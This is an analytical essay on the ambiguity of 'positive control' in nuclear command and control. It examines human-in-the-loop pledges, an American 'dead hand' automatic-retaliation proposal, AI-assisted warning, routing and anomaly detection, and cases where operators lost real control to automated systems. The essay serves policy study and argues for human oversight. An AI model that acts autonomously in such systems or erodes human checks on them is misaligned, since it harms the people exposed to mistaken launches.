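Strategic Command's promise is broader because it covers the warning and advice that come before a decision, the launch that follows, and the order to stop. Cotton committed the United States to keeping a person in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions" that the President makes about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The wording comes from the government's 2022 review of nuclear policy.

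France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, which used "human control and involvement" where Cotton used "in the loop". Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. The State Department also put this language into an early draft of its declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which it wanted many other governments to support. The final declaration does not mention nuclear weapons.

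In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on shorter wording. In the Chinese account that Lin quotes, they stressed the need for "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision, not who or what supplies the warning beforehand or fires the missile afterwards.

The difference would have mattered in September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported several American missiles on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a false alarm and did not report an attack. He had no say in whether to use nuclear weapons, but his job was to inform the people who did. A government that replaced him with software could still keep Biden and Xi's promise, but could not easily keep Cotton's.

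The table applies the three statements to three imaginary systems.

| System | Section 1638 | Strategic Command | Biden and Xi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software turns sensor data into a recommended strike and nobody checks it; the President decides and crews turn their keys | Fits | Probably breaks it, since no person takes part in informing the President | Fits |
| Officers assess the warning and the President decides; software then launches the missiles without crews | Breaks it | Breaks it | Fits |
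| In peacetime, the President switches on a system that launches by itself if Washington is destroyed | Breaks it, unless switching the system on counts as the human action | Breaks it, with the same exception | Unclear, because switching it on might count as the decision |

Lin's assessment of the first system is more pessimistic than the one in the table. He argues that a fully automated chain ending in a recommendation to the leader would technically satisfy a requirement for a human in the loop. He is right about "in the loop" as a slogan, and about the promise by Biden and Xi. His argument is less convincing for the American commitment he quotes, which explicitly includes the "critical" actions that inform the President. But he is right that the commitment's scope is uncertain, because nobody has said publicly which actions are critical, and an official could argue that merging radar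 data is not.

Even a person who takes part may have little influence. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a display that could describe the same event with either a green box reading "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red box reading "missile launch preparation detected." An officer would be in the loop in both cases, but software that chose the red box would already have made part of the officer's assessment.

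Unlike all the meanings of positive control, these statements distinguish people from machines. Scholars use positive and negative control to distinguish authorized orders from unauthorized ones. If a general got hold of the codes and launched a missile without the President's knowledge, negative control would have failed completely, but a literal reader of these statements would find human control intact because humans made the decision and turned the keys.

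Britain's wording is better on this point. As Lin quotes it, the British government promises to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. That excludes control by a rogue officer, who is human but has no political authority. The "at all times" part of the promise is harder to keep. If a British submarine lost contact with London, the only political control left on board would be the prime minister's letter in the safe, which nobody could revise.

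Conversely, a machine could in principle improve positive control, in the sense of assured use, while reducing human control. Software that launched weapons on a valid presidential order would not hesitate or fall ill, as a human officer might. Section 1638 and Cotton's promise both rule out such software, so they limit how a state may achieve assured use, even if the software would be more reliable.

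### Pilots and chemists

"Positive control" has a different meaning in US military doctrine on airspace, where it means that controllers identify, track and direct aircraft by electronic means, such as radar and radio. The alternative is procedural control, under which pilots keep to routes, heights and times agreed in advance.

By that definition, Strategic Air Command's 1958 "Positive Control" was largely procedural, since the turn-back rule worked even if headquarters had lost track of a bomber. That July, the Air Force used the phrase more loosely for patrolling bombers that headquarters could reach by radio, which was closer to what an air traffic controller would mean.

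The airspace meaning carries over to drones, where "positive control" usually suggests that an operator can steer the aircraft from moment to moment. If the link fails, the operator has lost positive control, even if the drone follows its programming and flies safely home.

An engineer who moves from drones to nuclear policy might read "the President has positive control of the missiles" as a claim that the President can steer them. No President can steer a missile that has left its silo, so any positive control in the airspace sense ends at launch.

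In science, a positive control is a sample used to check that a test works. A chemist testing tap water for lead will also test a sample known to contain lead. If the test does not find lead in that sample, it is not working, and a negative result for the tap water is unreliable. A negative control is a sample known to contain no lead, which should give no reaction.

AI researchers test their systems in much the same way. To check a program that looks for missile attacks, they could feed it data from a simulated attack as a positive control and data from a quiet day as a negative control. "The system passed its positive control" would mean it had detected the simulated attack. A reader who knew only the nuclear meanings might think the system had carried out an order or rejected a false one.

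In November 1979, a training tape was accidentally loaded into a live American warning computer and caused a false alarm. A chemist would call the tape a positive control, and the computer passed the test by detecting the simulated attack. But the officers who saw the result did not know it was a test, and recognizing it as one required someone to look beyond the data. Lin thinks that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack too, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would show.

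### Dictionaries and translators

The Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms has long defined "positive control" as a method of airspace control, so a reader who looked the phrase up there would probably get the wrong meaning.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that nuclear powers begin their talks on AI with confidence-building measures and shared terminology. "Positive control" would be a difficult term to start with because Russian has two common words for "control". *Kontrol'* often suggests checking or supervision, as in the Russian term for arms control, while *upravlenie* suggests directing something, as in the command of troops. Translating the phrase with *kontrol'* would nudge readers toward prevention, while *upravlenie* would nudge them toward assured use.

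"Positive" is no easier to translate. Nuclear diplomats, like Hays, also use "positive" and "negative" to describe security assurances. A positive security assurance is a promise to help a state under nuclear threat, and a negative one is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against one. Chinese diplomats translate "positive" in these terms as *jiji*, which also means "active". If a translator used *jiji* for "positive control", Chinese readers might well understand it as "active control", which could describe either a guard at a vault or a President giving an order. The laboratory term "positive control" avoids this confusion in Chinese because its usual translation, *yangxing duizhao*, uses a word for "comparison" instead of "control".

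## Which arguments about AI change once the meaning is fixed?

Most people who argue about AI in nuclear forces never use the phrase "positive control", so it can't have misled many of them. The ambiguity could still confuse readers when somebody shortens an argument for a briefing or a headline. "AI will strengthen positive control" might reassure one reader that the weapons will fire on order and another that they won't fire by mistake.

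Five arguments can be shortened in that way. Hays uses and defines the phrase "positive control" in one of them. The one-sentence versions of the other four are invented, though the reasoning behind three of those four has been published.

### Keeping the lines open

The sentence "AI that keeps communications working strengthens positive control" is invented, but the military makes the same argument in other words. In *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Trevithick (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman, a senior planner for the Air Force's bombers and silo missiles, described at a conference how orders might travel in future. He said that with "signals going in 100 different directions", some of them compromised, a human operator could not tell which route was safest. He wants AI to pick the fastest and most secure one.

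Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest version of this argument. Today's communication networks survive damage mainly because they have separate routes through space, through the air and on the ground. Software that monitored the whole network could find the best route at any moment and set up new routes as an attack cut existing ones. Hruby and Miller think this would probably make a crisis safer. Conventional and nuclear forces share some communication systems, so an attack in a conventional war could damage nuclear links, perhaps unintentionally. Leaders have less reason to escalate if they can restore those links quickly.

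With the meaning spelled out, the claim is that AI makes a President's order more likely to reach the crews. That follows if the software works, and it is a claim about assured use. It does not follow that crews are less likely to obey a false order. Suppose a damaged network delivers 80 percent of messages and AI routing raises that to 98 percent. A genuine order now gets through more often, but so does a forged one that an enemy has managed to insert. Only authentication can stop the forgery, and better routing does not improve authentication. (Neuman's version covers slightly more, because a secure route makes it harder to tamper with a message on the way.)

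The software could also create new dangers. Hruby and Miller point out that any AI system gives attackers another way in, through its algorithms or its data. They recommend that the military learn from less dangerous networks before using such software in NC3. One of their examples is a third party sending fake signals of an incoming missile attack. A President could then give a genuine order in response to a false warning, and reliable communications would deliver it promptly.

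Better communication links can indirectly help prevent unwanted use, because they also carry orders to stop and give leaders less reason to delegate in advance the ability to fire.

### Software that checks and blocks

Hays suggests that advanced verification systems might strengthen both positive and negative control at the stage where permissive action links unlock the weapons. The software would improve authentication, look for anomalies and monitor the weapons' status. Hays defines both terms, so readers can see that he is making one claim about assured use and another about prevention.

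He also gives reasons for doubt. Automation could leave people less time to decide, and an enemy might corrupt or deceive software that controls arming. Designers of permissive action links deliberately slowed the process to leave room for human oversight, and that delay may not suit AI that engineers have tuned for speed.

Whether both of his claims hold depends on what the software does when it is unsure. Suppose crews would act on a genuine order 95 percent of the time, and a new program blocks 99 percent of forged orders but also 2 percent of genuine ones. Prevention improves greatly, but the chance that a genuine order succeeds falls to about 93 percent. If the program only warns the crew and lets them override it, fewer genuine orders fail, but a convincing forgery is more likely to succeed. Even a short delay could matter for a silo missile that must launch before enemy warheads arrive.

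An anomaly detector trained on peacetime traffic would never have seen a real launch order, so it might treat one as the most unusual message of all. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised the general problem that there is no training data for nuclear war at the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *PONI Live Debate* (January 2025). AI models have improved a great deal since then, but they still don't have such data to learn from.

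Another participant suggested a simpler check, an automatic alert before take-off to confirm that crews had kept track of their nuclear weapons. It might have helped at Minot in 2007. Scharre was there to argue against relying on AI for nuclear decisions, but he agreed that simple automation like this could be useful. The alert would improve custody and would hardly ever get in the way of a President's order. The sensors Lin describes, which recognize people by their walk, are a harder case because they might lock out an officer with a sprained ankle.

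*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists the possible benefits of autonomous systems separately: more reliability, a lower risk of accidents, and more time for leaders in a crisis. Summarizing these benefits as "strengthens positive control" would not distinguish reliability from accident prevention and would leave out the extra time.

### An American "dead hand"

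The best-known proposal for automatic retaliation is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They start from the shrinking time the President has to decide on a response. A hypersonic cruise missile might reach its target in only six minutes, and an enemy who thought the President could not respond in time might be tempted to attack.

Lowther and McGiffin's remedy is for the President to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry out that response. They never use the phrase "positive control", but "automatic retaliation secures positive control" would be a natural summary of their argument.

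The name "dead hand" comes from a Soviet system also called Perimeter. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had no link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Lowther and McGiffin had in mind a more ambitious system that would itself assess the attack and select the response.

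The argument for an automated response is strong if "positive control" means assured use, because the response would no longer depend on whether the President was alive, awake or reachable. But the President's advance decision is an order to respond in a certain way only if a certain attack occurs. The machine carries out that order if the attack is real, but if the sensors are wrong, it launches a strike that the President never meant to order. A lawyer might still call that launch authorized because the President approved the system, but anyone who uses "positive control" to mean prevention would call it a disaster.

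The purpose of an automatic response is to deter an attack so that no launch ever happens. An article on War on the Rocks quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on this point: the "more automatic it is, the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions".

Schwartz and Horowitz tested part of this idea in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. They described a future Russian invasion of Estonia and varied the threat Russia made to keep NATO out. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. All three studies gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not.

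The experiments measured what people believe about a threat, not how safely a machine would behave, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a machine. In their scenario, the aggressor has the machine. If automation makes threats more believable, it could help a state that wants to seize territory as well as one that wants to be left alone.

An example with invented figures shows how safe such a machine would have to be. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is one in 10,000 each year, and fear of an automatic response halves it. The machine then prevents one war every 20,000 years on average. Assuming a war started by mistake is just as bad, the machine does more good than harm only if it starts one less than once every 20,000 years on average. A single launch caused by a stray training tape, like the one behind the false alarm of 1979, would cancel the benefit expected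 over 20,000 years.

### What the critics and Lowther said next

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the proposal as "Give artificial intelligence control over the launch button." A CSIS commentary shared the concern about time but rejected the proposal because AI might cause a catastrophic mistake.

O'Brien (2019) also disputed the worry in *Whither Skynet*. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are hard to detect, but that danger dates from the Cold War. O'Brien also doubted that a machine could handle the false, ambiguous and missing data of a real crisis. He thought AI could help analysts connect scattered pieces of intelligence, but should not make the decision.

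He preferred mobile command posts, backup equipment, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort for submarine captains. A letter of last resort is also a decision made in advance, but a person judges whether the time has come to act on it, and the crew of a submarine hidden at sea can usually take longer than six minutes to find out.

Two months after the proposal appeared, Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He said the "dead hand" title was a provocation to draw readers to a neglected subject, and that AI was only one of four options. The others were a force that could survive a first strike and respond, a policy of striking first on good intelligence, and missiles close enough to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure.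 He also argued that people make mistakes too, and that AI would need the same layers of security that have protected against human error.

Lowther's complaint is only partly fair. The original article presented four options without settling on one, and it warned that AI was "no panacea". But it also described AI that would "decide which response is appropriate", so Field's summary was close to accurate. And if Lowther's layers of security included people, the system would lose some of the speed that was the reason for building it. In March 2024 he and McGiffin returned to the subject on War on the Rocks and kept the provocative name, in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

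This exchange comes closest to a real confusion in print. Lowther and Field both use "control", without "positive", but for different features of the same system. Lowther wants adversaries to be certain that, whatever happens, America "can command and control its nuclear forces", meaning that the response will happen. When Field writes that AI would get control, he means that a machine would trigger the launch.

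A similar difference may explain why Lin writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no serious proposal has emerged to entrust a computer with the decision to launch. Either he counts the President's advance choice as the decision, or he does not consider the "dead hand" proposal serious.

### Taking off on a machine's warning

No one seems to have made the next argument, which is that AI warning makes early launch acceptable because forces under positive control can be turned back. Its parts do have some support. Hruby and Miller think AI could speed up warning by combining data from satellites, perhaps giving it even before radar detects a missile. And the Air Force argued in 1958 that bombers could safely take off on a doubtful warning.

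The conclusion holds, at best, for bombers, because nobody can call back a missile. Yet leaders would feel most pressure to launch silo missiles early, because an enemy knows where they are, while they can wait to launch missiles from a submarine at sea. The argument therefore fails for the weapons to which a state would most want to apply it. Lin mentions that getting rid of silo missiles would also reduce the danger, because no one would have to launch them on a warning.

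Even for bombers, the turn-back rule makes a false alarm look less dangerous than it is. The adversary sees armed bombers taking off and doesn't know their instructions. Suppose each take-off on a false alarm has a 1 percent chance of convincing Russia that an attack has begun. If one such take-off happens per decade, the risk over ten years is 1 percent. If commanders trust AI warning enough to launch the bombers on a false alarm once a year, the risk rises to nearly 10 percent, even if every crew turns back as instructed.

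Faster warnings may also be less accurate. Hruby and Miller explain that a program predicting where a hypersonic missile will land gets more accurate the longer it tracks the missile, but waiting for a better prediction leaves leaders less time to respond. There is also little real flight data to train the program on. A commander who thinks take-off is harmless has a reason to act on the early, less accurate prediction.

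### A person at the end of the chain

"A human in the loop keeps nuclear forces under positive control" is another invented sentence, but officials often give the same reassurance. At the conference that Trevithick covered, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, promised that "there will always be a human making the decision". He said that human would be the President and told people not to worry.

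If positive control means preventing a machine from starting a war by itself, Gebara's conclusion follows. But the promise does not cover the warnings and advice the President receives, so a President could order a strike because of a false alarm and still be in the loop.

Neuman, on the same panel, gave the human a different job. He said a person has to make sure the data is right, because AI is only as good as its data. That is a sensible aim, but the person needs another source to compare with the program's output. If software raises ten false warnings, an officer with a separate radar might catch nine of them, while one who sees only the software's summary might catch one, even though both officers are in the loop.

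The person's place in the chain also matters. According to Hruby and Miller, American analysts check a satellite's warning before it goes to the leadership. In Russia, an automatic warning goes directly to the leaders, and the officer on duty can argue through a separate channel that it is an error. Perimeter put its officer at the end of the chain. By the time the decision reached the bunker, its automatic checks had already indicated that a nuclear weapon had exploded and the leadership was probably dead, and the officer might have had little means of verifying this.

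At the CSIS debate, Scharre gave a wartime example from 2003, when the highly automated Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. "The humans were not in control," he said. "The machine was." The operators were nominally in charge, but they did not understand what the system was doing.

Shanahan expects the same problem to spread well beyond the warning system. People under stress tend to trust machines too much, and an error in one program can feed into others. He argues that a ban on automated launch is relatively easy to write, but that in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that help develop nuclear options. Specialists had noticed the slogan's weakness before then, as the title *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) suggests.

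### Does context already settle the meaning?

A specialist could object that this rewriting is unnecessary. People who work on nuclear command know from context whether a colleague is talking about launching or not launching, and their disagreements are about how much risk of each failure to accept.

The published record supports the part about context. None of the five arguments has failed in print because two specialists understood "positive control" differently. Hays defines the term, and Avin and Amadae set out both requirements without needing it. At the CSIS debate, Scharre and his opponent, the former defense official Sarah Mineiro, explained the always/never rule in the same way but disagreed about nearly everything else.

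What remains in dispute after the rewriting is not always how much risk to accept:

| Argument | What people can still disagree about |
|---|---|
| AI keeps communications working | Whether the software closes more weak points than it opens |
| Software checks or blocks an action | How many genuine orders it may delay or block in order to stop a false one |
| Automatic retaliation | Whether time is really running out, how many mistaken launches would be too many, and whether a machine may ever make this choice |
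| AI warning makes early launch acceptable | For missiles, almost nothing; for bombers, how an adversary would react |
| A human in the loop is enough | Whether people can really check the software in the time they have |

Only the row on checking and blocking is mainly about trading one failure for the other. The disputes about communications and human checking are largely factual, and engineers could settle parts of them with tests. Automatic retaliation also raises a moral question that better accuracy would not answer. O'Brien argues that a computer must never make a strategic decision, "no matter the threats", because it can't be held accountable.

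Accountability is difficult even when a person makes the final choice. Mineiro said that responsibility always comes back to the human who decides. But when the moderator asked whether anyone could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to the information and something went wrong, she said no.

Mineiro and Scharre do not fit the objection neatly either, because neither of them asked for more tolerance of risk. Scharre said nuclear command needs zero tolerance for failure, and Mineiro called it the one area where she would never choose to accept risk. They disagreed about whether AI would add to the danger or reduce it. She thought faster analysis would give a President more time to think. He feared that a President who didn't know whether to trust the analysis would only be more confused. (It was a staged debate, and Mineiro warned at the start that she was probably exaggerating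 a little.)

Part of their disagreement may still have been about what "AI" means. Mineiro joked that the roughly 100 people in the room had at least 200 definitions of it. She mostly meant programs that find patterns in large amounts of data, and she did not want generative AI to help plan a nuclear response. Scharre mostly meant complex systems that their operators don't understand, and he had no objection to autopilots or to AI that helps design computer chips. They would probably have agreed on many particular programs. Software that interprets missile warnings is the main exception, because it finds patterns in data and its operators may not understand it.
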